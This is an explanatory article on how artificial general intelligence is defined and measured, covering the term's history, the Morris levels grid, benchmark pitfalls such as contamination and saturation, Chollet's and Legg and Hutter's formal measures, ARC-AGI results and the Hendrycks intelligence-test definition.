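# Measuring Progress Toward Artificial General Intelligence Against Human and Animal Abilities

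## What artificial general intelligence means and how a benchmark could measure it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability, in contrast to narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. A person who plays chess can also cook, read a contract and learn a new card game in an evening. Researchers share this rough idea but disagree about which abilities count, how good a system has to be at them and which people it has to match, so they also disagree about which tests would show progress.

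Because AGI has no agreed definition, people can claim it has arrived without giving anyone a way to check or refute the claim. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said it had arrived. The AGI Society, a scholarly body for the field, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither of them specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

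### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Most of the paper concerns self-replicating factories and the military balance, but it also discusses AGI as a second technology that could automate a war economy. Gubrud meant AI that is at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the work of a human mind in nearly any phase of industry or war, from managing a mine to planning a battle. The important criterion was whether such systems could replace people, so they did not have to be conscious or copy the brain's design. People tire, make mistakes and resist being sent to senseless wars, and machines that took over their jobs would remove those limits.

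The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI". The title seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence", the same phrase Gubrud had used. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) date Legg's coinage to 2001 and write that he did not know of Gubrud's paper. Legg is a co-author of their Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*.

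Goertzel avoided the existing label "strong AI" because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether programmed computers have minds. Its opposite, "weak AI", also seemed insulting to the makers of a machine like Deep Blue, IBM's formidable chess computer. "Artificial general intelligence" also echoed the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

The preface to Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006) concedes that the term is not fully well defined, but loosely describes it as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve new ones. An AI that mastered any new puzzle within minutes, but that no one would trust to run a mine, would meet much of this definition and fail Gubrud's earlier one.

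Goertzel then built a field around the name, with a workshop in Bethesda in 2006 and annual conferences from 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), he said that many AI researchers had held such ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations.

The meaning of AGI changed as the term spread. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Definitions also differ in how capable a machine must be. The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that Legg now uses "minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and "full AGI"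 for the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. One definition in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires a machine to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

### Generality and performance

Some of this confusion comes from conflating generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, with performance, how well it does any one of them. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026) illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but weak. These models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, would attempt almost any request in words, though they were barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes from this that AGI arrived with those early models, because the G requires only generality.

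Most definitions require performance as well as generality. The best-known attempt to combine the two is the grid in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which has six rows for performance and two columns for generality. The narrow column is for systems that do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. The general column is for systems that do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The examples below and their placements come from the paper and date from September 2023.

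| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not rated | Calculator software | Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
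| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None yet; this cell is "artificial superintelligence" |

Leaving out the "No AI" row, the table's four corners are SHRDLU (narrow and weak), AlphaFold (narrow and superhuman), the ChatGPT of 2023 (general and weak) and an empty cell for a system that is general and superhuman. A calculator beats everyone at long division, so on performance alone it belongs beside AlphaFold, but Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because they do not count it as AI. This fits poorly with their first principle, which is to judge systems by what they can do rather than how they do it.

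The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate writers. A system earns a level in the general column by reaching the threshold on most tasks, not by its average score. Suppose a system scores at the 99th percentile on 45 tasks out of 100 and at the 30th on the other 55. The grid rates it Emerging because it reaches the 50th percentile on fewer than half the tasks, even though its average, the 61st percentile, would suggest Competent. This rule handles jagged profiles, in which a system's abilities are far above human level in some areas and below it in others.

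The scheme is useful partly because it places rival definitions of AGI on a single grid. Morris and colleagues match the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI to the Emerging level, Legg's older definition (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do) to Competent, and a standard of wholesale labour replacement to Virtuoso. Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore be thinking of different levels.

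The generality column is much less exact than the performance rows. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks that make up the general range, and they decline to say what share a system must pass. They write "most" in their definition but expect a very high percentage in their discussion of testing. A system that passes 60 tasks in 100 meets the first standard but not the second. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the grid because it treats generality as something a system either has or lacks. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five degrees of generality instead of two. Their objection seems right, because a program that handles all office work surely differs in breadth from one that handles only law and accounting, and the grid has no intermediate column for the second.

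### How a test score supports a claim about ability

Morris and colleagues did not provide a test for placing real systems on their grid. Doing so requires a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. To argue that a system has an ability, testers sample tasks from the area they care about, score the system on them, and compare its score with people's scores. They then infer that the system has the ability in general, including on tasks that nobody tested.

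Testers can estimate a system's success rate on a large pool of tasks by giving it a random sample of them. If it solves 80 of 100 sampled tasks, its success rate on the whole pool is between about 72% and 88%, with 95% confidence. This estimate applies only to the pool the tasks came from. No one has a list of all the cognitive tasks people can do, and Morris and colleagues think such a list is impossible, so no benchmark for AGI can be a random sample of all those tasks. They suggest a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks.

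Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, are in a system's training data. Language models train on huge quantities of web text, which can include published benchmarks and their answers. A contaminated score may reflect recall of the answers rather than the reasoning the testers meant to measure. The standard remedy is a held-out test, whose items the testers keep from developers. Burnell and colleagues want all tests of AGI to work this way, and they note that many of the good existing benchmarks are fully public. Outsiders cannot inspect the questions in a held-out test, so Burnell and colleagues also ask for an independent audit of the tasks and results.

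The score depends on more than the model. Answers vary from one run to the next, sometimes widely on tasks with many steps. The harness, the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its notes or memory and carries out its actions, can have a larger effect. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use. They admit the drawback that a model's measured intelligence then changes with its harness.

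Another difficulty is saturation, when the best systems score so close to 100% that a benchmark no longer separates them. Two systems that both score 99% may still differ greatly in ability. Saturation also means that any statement about what AI cannot do needs a date. In 2023 Morris and colleagues listed mathematics among the tasks on which language models were only Emerging, but Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* cites gold-medal results at the mathematical Olympiad.

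Comparing a system with people requires a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. The choice of group can decide the result. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, while Morris and colleagues compare systems with skilled adults. A system that drafts contracts better than 95% of the general sample but better than only 30% of lawyers would be near the top of the first scale and below Competent on the second. Todd favours the skilled group because employers hire specialists rather than people at random. Test conditions also matter, and Burnell and colleagues would give people and machines the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

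The next step is to infer ability from the score. This inference depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, can lack this validity. A judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, but Morris and colleagues observe that in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool. Tests made for humans may also lack construct validity when given to machines. Repeating a long string of digits tests a person's memory because it is difficult, whereas any computer can store the string.

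To show that a system falls short of a level of AGI, Morris and colleagues write, a critic need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But no finite list of completed tasks proves that a system has reached that level. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, proposed five tasks for an AGI, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. A machine that failed some of them might well not be an AGI, but one that did all five could still be unable to do a sixth. At best, a system can succeed at so many tasks that its remaining failures are too rare or too odd to matter in practice.

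### Four positions on what to test

Which tasks belong in the sample depends on what the tester takes general intelligence to be, and researchers hold four main positions.

One view is that AGI is the ability to learn any task a person can. Its best-known advocate is François Chollet, whose ARC-AGI puzzles are now run by ARC Prize. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the term's history, quotes his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which means how much new skill a learner gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. People who hold this view test systems on held-out puzzles and games that no training could have covered, and they look at how much practice a system needs as well as whether it succeeds.

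Burnell and colleagues instead take AGI to be the full range of human mental abilities. They would test memory, attention, reasoning, social understanding and other abilities with separate tasks. They would report a profile of the results because a single total can hide a serious weakness behind several strengths.

Another group argues that machines should first match animals and young children, who develop an everyday understanding of objects, space and other agents without schooling. The group takes its tests from infant laboratories and from comparative cognition, the experimental study of mental abilities across animal species. A typical test checks whether the subject still looks for food that has disappeared behind a screen.

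The last position is that tests should measure useful work instead of general intelligence. It is the closest of the four to Gubrud's original concern, and OpenAI's charter reflects a version of it by defining AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson similarly proposed an "employment test", which would track the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Supporters of this position would give a system real assignments and judge the results as an employer would. They care most about predictive validity, or how well a test score predicts performance outside the test, so a puzzle score that predicts nothing about work matters little to them. Burnell and colleagues partly agree, since they regard trials on real workflows as essential before anyone deploys a system and as a complement to tests of mental ability.

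## The view that general intelligence is the ability to learn any task a person can

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's puzzle tests, defines an AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A system that started out knowing very little could meet this standard even if one that already did every job in an office failed it.

"Any" covers every skill a person could learn, including skills for jobs that do not exist yet, and excludes whatever no person can learn. "Acquire" means that testers have to watch the system learn something new, because a skill it already has may have come from its developers or its training data. "As efficiently" compares how much data, time, computing power or risk the system and a person need to learn the skill. A program that needed ten thousand years of simulated driving to match a new driver would have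 the skill but would not meet the definition, since people learn to drive in a few dozen lessons.

The main attraction of this definition is that it avoids relying on checklists of completed tasks, which can never prove general ability. If a system quickly learns many varied and unfamiliar tasks, testers have good reason to expect it to learn the next one too, without having to list everything people do. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, add that a definition based on learning has an obvious metric, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, while one based on performance needs an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

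### Why skill alone is weak evidence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent. One way is to build in knowledge. Suppose an engineer reads an IQ question, works out the answer and writes a program that produces it. The program answers correctly, but the engineer did all the thinking, and the program is useless on a different question.

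Developers can also raise a program's skill by giving it more data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a huge table of game situations, each paired with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough data it could play any video game well, but it would have learned nothing it could use elsewhere. He thought the deep learning systems of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its release to the public, players well below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it.

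People easily overrate skilled AI systems because skill is good evidence of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn much else. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a chess program, because its programmers may have supplied the knowledge it uses. Chollet concludes that a test of intelligence has to control for both built-in knowledge and training data.

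### Skill-acquisition efficiency, term by term

Chollet wants a test to measure skill-acquisition efficiency, and he gives a formula for it. The formula expresses everything in lengths of computer programs. It measures a task by the shortest program that does the task well enough, called "the solution" here.

Priors are the information about the task that the system has before training starts. Chollet measures them as the fraction of the solution that the system already contains, so information irrelevant to the task hardly counts.

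Experience is the useful new information that the system receives during training, again measured as a fraction of the solution. A repeated lesson counts as new until the system has absorbed it, so a slow learner's total can exceed 1.

Generalisation difficulty is how far practice falls short of preparing the learner for the real task. It is measured as the fraction of the solution still missing once the shortest program that gets every practice case right is combined with whatever the system knew at the start. Chollet uses points on a line to show that the simplest rule for past cases can be a poor guide to new ones. The practice points are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if above zero", but it gives the wrong answer for a test point at −0.1 labelled "true". A longer program that stores the practice points and copies the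 label of the nearest one gets it right.

For each task, these terms combine as follows:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Value is how much the tester cares about the task, and skill is the level the system has to reach. Chollet averages the result over the possible courses of training, counting failed training as zero, and then over all the tasks in the chosen range.

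In an example with invented numbers, two programs learn to play a card game equally well, and the solution is 1,000 bits long. One program, the veteran, starts with 800 of those bits because its developers wrote them in. It needs to see the other 200 twice to learn them, so its experience is 400 bits. The other program, the novice, starts with only 100 bits and learns the remaining 900 after seeing them once. The shortest program that wins every practice game leaves out some things that matter only in later games. Given that program, the veteran would still lack 60 bits of the solution and the novice 300.

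| | Veteran | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.05 | 0.30 |

At equal skill and value, the novice is rated six times as intelligent. Most of the gap comes from generalisation difficulty, because a system that starts with 80% of the solution can be missing at most 20% of it. Built-in knowledge therefore lowers the result by both shrinking the numerator and enlarging the denominator. Extra practice lowers it too. If the novice had needed every lesson three times to reach the same skill, its experience would have been 2.7 and its result about 0.11.

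Chollet does not present this as the only true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, expresses the common doubt that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as a sign of intelligence. The formula also counts only information. Chollet mentions computing power, time, energy and risk as factors that others might add, and these can matter a great deal. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on his puzzles, systems with similar accuracy differ in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

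### The universal measure of Legg and Hutter

An older proposal, Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), covers many more tasks. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observations and the money is the reward. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess.

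Their measure adds up an agent's performance over every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- Υ(π), the Greek capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in the environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
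- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Unequal weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

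An agent cannot know in advance which environment it is in, so it needs to learn to score well across all of them. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher than the chess computer Deep Blue, which scores almost nothing outside chess. Unlike Chollet, Legg and Hutter do not lower an agent's score for what it knew at the start.

Nobody can compute Υ. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. Even if K were known, a tester could try only a finite sample of the environments. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though no set of checks can prove that a sequence meets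 it. Chollet's formula also relies on shortest programs, so it can't be computed either, and he hopes only to approximate it.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) describes two further problems. The length of a program depends on the computer it is written for, so the ranking of agents depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. The weights also favor very simple environments so heavily that an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

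Chollet objects to the range of tasks. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can beat the others only on a particular range of problems, so he thinks anyone measuring intelligence has to specify that range. Human intelligence is also limited to a range. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when the goal is the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They handle puzzles well in two dimensions, with difficulty in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, which lets people run, swim and climb Everest but would not help them on the surface of Venus.

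He therefore limits his measure to tasks that matter to people, and gives all others a value of zero. This makes the measure subjective, since someone has to choose the values. It still seems the better choice for judging progress toward human-level AI. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score much higher than some machine learning programs on their own scale, which would make it of little use for measuring how close a machine is to a person.

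### Bennett's artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that both measures wrongly treat intelligence as a property of software. A program does nothing until hardware runs it, and whether it succeeds depends on its body and the world it acts in, including the people who judge the result. Bennett also cites a proof that a suitable choice of reference machine can make any agent optimal on the Legg–Hutter measure.

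Following the AI researcher Pei Wang, Bennett defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, which include energy as well as data. He applies the definition to the whole system of software, hardware and surroundings. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. An AGI is then an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It must plan useful experiments, learn what causes what, and decide when to stop exploring and act on what it knows.

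Bennett also argues that Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, equates simplicity with generality. In experiments on binary arithmetic, he found that choosing the least restrictive rule that fitted the examples, instead of the simplest, improved generalisation by 110% to 500%. His criticism applies better to Legg and Hutter than to Chollet, because the simplest rule fails in Chollet's example of the points on a line.

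Comparing systems by the sets of tasks they can learn has the drawback of leaving most pairs unranked. If one robot can learn carpentry but not surgery and another can learn surgery but not carpentry, neither counts as more adaptable. The picture of a scientist is more useful for test design because a scientist has to gather evidence, whereas in the early ARC puzzles the solver starts with all of it.

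### The design of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published the first puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which later became ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a diagonal line continues until it hits a red obstacle, then rebounds. In another, the answer is whichever shape appears most often. The grids are up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. The solver has to choose the size of the answer grid and fill in every cell correctly.

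Chollet designed the puzzles to apply the controls in his theory. To control for priors, he left out language, arrows and other learned symbols and relied only on core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, space, number and agents that people are thought to have from infancy. To control for experience, he gave each puzzle its own rule and very few examples. He kept 200 of the 1,000 original puzzles private so that developers could not solve them in advance and write the answers into a program.

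The ARC-AGI-1 score is just the percentage of puzzles solved, which makes it much simpler than the theory. It does not measure priors, experience or generalisation difficulty, and Chollet listed its failure to measure the last of these among the test's weaknesses. The score could therefore support a claim about efficient learning only if the test's design held those three factors roughly equal for people and machines.

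The first evidence on human performance came from only two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles and between them solved every one. ARC Prize tested more people on ARC-AGI-2, which it released in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, often with several steps. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that more than 400 untrained people took part and spent about 300 seconds on each puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. This shows that people can solve every puzzle in the set, but not that a typical person would score 100%.

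### From 20% to above 90%

For years the puzzles were very hard for machines. The first public competition, in 2020, attracted 913 teams, and the winning program solved only about 20% of the private puzzles. It tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Large language models improved on most other benchmarks as they grew, but without extra reasoning they still did badly on this one.

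Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network trains further on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3 models made progress by using long chains of reasoning. This pattern is evidence for Chollet's view, because if the puzzles had tested only stored knowledge, the larger models should have done well without further training or long reasoning.

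The table gives some of the main results. The competition scores are from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) and *ARC-AGI-3*, and the 2026 scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner, brute-force search | about 20% | – |
| 2024 | Best competition entry, test-time training | 53.5% | – |
| November 2025 | Competition winner, NVARC | – | 24% |
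| Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | – | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a harness from Poetiq | – | 54% |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

These scores are not strictly comparable. The competition entries were tested on fully private puzzles, while a separate set used for interim scores has passed through the servers of commercial AI companies and may have leaked. Costs also differ widely, from about $0.20 per puzzle for NVARC to $0.81 for Gemini 3 Pro and $31 for Gemini with the harness that raised its score to 54%. Both of Gemini's increases came from changing the software around the same model, which supports Bennett's point about judging whole systems.

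The best models have saturated ARC-AGI-1, where ten entries from June to November 2026 tied at 98.5%. They have nearly saturated ARC-AGI-2, but it still separates them from weaker models such as Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 49.3% in November.

Some of the most interesting results for Chollet's theory come from systems with much lower scores. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, starts from scratch on each puzzle and is trained on no other data. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card. It has had far less experience than any large language model, but under Chollet's rules it can't be compared directly with a model that scores 98.5%, because efficiency can be compared only between systems that reach the same level of skill.

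### What the models had already absorbed

By the end of 2025, ARC's designers doubted that the best models' scores reflected learning alone. Language models receive each puzzle as rows of digits, which are shown as colours only to people. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. Those are the correct colours in ARC, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material. They could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had helped.

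The colour names are strong evidence that a model has seen ARC puzzles before, but weak evidence that this gave it an unfair advantage. Hundreds of the puzzles have been public since 2019, so it would be surprising if a model trained on the web had never seen them, and knowing that 3 means green does not solve a puzzle. A more serious possibility is that developers train models on puzzles made to resemble ARC. A model can generate new puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers and then train on the reasoning that worked. Repeated millions of times, this would cover most types of rule in the private puzzles. ARC's designers believe that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose, and the 2025 competition winner openly relied on artificial puzzles.

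In Chollet's terms, practice of this kind gives a model more priors and reduces how much it must generalise to solve each new puzzle. The score reflects neither change, so the test loses the control it depended on. A score of 95.8% still shows that a model can work out the rules of puzzles it has never seen, which takes more than recall, but not that it learned to do so as efficiently as the untrained people who solved the same puzzles. To establish that, testers would need to know how much similar material each model had trained on, or use private puzzles that differ substantially from anything public. ARC Prize took the second approach with ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with unfamiliar games and scores systems by how few actions they need.

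Even a clean score would not show how much the puzzles have to do with general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition tied closely to one class of puzzle may only measure aptitude for that class. Chollet anticipated this objection in 2019. He suggested that a program that could solve ARC as well as people do could also learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative and noted that nobody had yet checked whether ARC scores predicted anything else. The objection therefore applies more to the test than to the definition, since "any skill a human can" covers far more than coloured grids.

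### Are people general learners?

A more basic objection is that people are not general learners either, so it makes no sense to call a machine that matches them "general". Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, made this case in December 2025 on *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He argued that humans are bad at chess because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory, and that they fail to notice how specialised they are.

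Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he said that the brain approximates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and that such a system could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had missed how remarkable it is that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747.

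In their paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues answered that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Being an approximate Turing machine is not enough for general intelligence. An old home computer is one too, and with unlimited time it could in a sense learn almost anything by trying one program after another until one fitted the data, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. People stand out because they learn so much with little time and data, which is why the words "as efficiently as a human can" matter in ARC Prize's definition. Hassabis's point about the invention of chess is stronger than the Turing machine argument. It shows that human learning reaches far beyond the tasks that shaped it, even if it covers only a small part of all possible tasks.

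Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "general". *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) starts from a similar observation, that there are things no human can learn, but keeps the word and concludes that humans are not general intelligences. Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as a contradiction, but it is not a problem for a definition that explicitly refers to the skills a human can acquire. Someone could accept everything LeCun says about human limits and still use that definition to compare machines with people.

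The dispute also affects which tasks researchers aim for. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which would learn to outperform people at anything important that people do and would also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Like Chollet, they would measure the speed of learning, but they would include tasks beyond human ability. ARC's designers keep only puzzles that people have solved, so a machine would get no credit for also being able to learn things no person can.

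## The view that general intelligence is the full range of human mental abilities

Some researchers take general intelligence to be the full range of human mental abilities, because a system could do well on a test of efficient learning and badly at many ordinary tasks. It could learn every new puzzle as quickly as a person and still forget each conversation overnight, misread charts or fail to notice when it is guessing. These researchers want to test each ability separately and compare the results with people's.

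Human abilities are a natural template because people are the only undisputed example of general intelligence. They also make testing manageable, because the many tasks people can do draw on a much smaller number of abilities, such as memory, attention and reasoning. Psychologists have spent more than a century mapping those abilities and have built tests for many of them.

Separate tests also help to explain failures. Suppose an AI assistant organises a conference badly. It may have misread the floor plan, forgotten a speaker's request or scheduled the sessions in an impossible order. A single score for the whole job would not distinguish these causes, but separate tests of vision, memory and planning might. The cause matters because a system that forgets speakers' requests will probably also forget patients' allergies and customers' complaints.

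### A definition built on intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in how good it is at each. The comparison is with one person, not the pooled knowledge of all educated people, so an AGI need not be both a surgeon and a patent lawyer. The definition leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how. Even with these exclusions, many people with university degrees would fall short of a perfect score, which requires mastery of everything tested.

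The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is named after three psychologists and underlies almost all the major IQ tests that clinicians give to individuals. The theory is based mainly on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, but are not especially likely to have large vocabularies, a psychologist may attribute the first two skills to a shared memory ability. Many such analyses have produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

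Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten domains. Each domain counts for 10% of the total, and its ten points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, deduction gets two points, induction four, theory of mind (working out what other people know and believe) two, planning one and adaptation one. In one theory-of-mind question, a shopper picks up a sealed can of mouldy crisps, and the system has to judge whether she knows about the mould. For adaptation, the system has to use feedback on each attempt to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards. The ARC puzzles, which are central to Chollet's approach, also belong in this domain, so they can affect at most a tenth of the score.

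Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task and give examples instead of providing a fixed set of automatically marked questions. A human grader then tries the system on similar tasks, using the best tests available at the time. Success on a particular dataset is usually necessary for earning the points but not sufficient. This makes the definition harder to train for and keeps it usable after any one benchmark is outdated. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the drawback that two graders can give the same system different totals. Burnell and colleagues also complain that earlier proposals, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Graders therefore compare the system with their own idea of a well-educated adult more than with the measured scores of real people.

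The weights are also debatable. Giving each domain ten points makes planning worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while generating images and short videos is worth three. Hendrycks and colleagues say other weights would be reasonable, so a gap of a few points between two systems means little.

### Where GPT-4 and GPT-5 lost points

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues reported total scores of 27% for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 57% for its 2025 successor, GPT-5. The table shows each model's score out of ten in each domain.

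| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Current affairs and popular culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction, all of adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, and most tasks with images or video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
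| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | All points for avoiding invented facts, some for fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, half of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgement |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |

Of the 30 points that separate the two models, 12 are for handling images and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not do. Another 17 are for reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and the remaining point is for general knowledge. The total therefore combines improvements in thinking with the new ability to handle images and sound.

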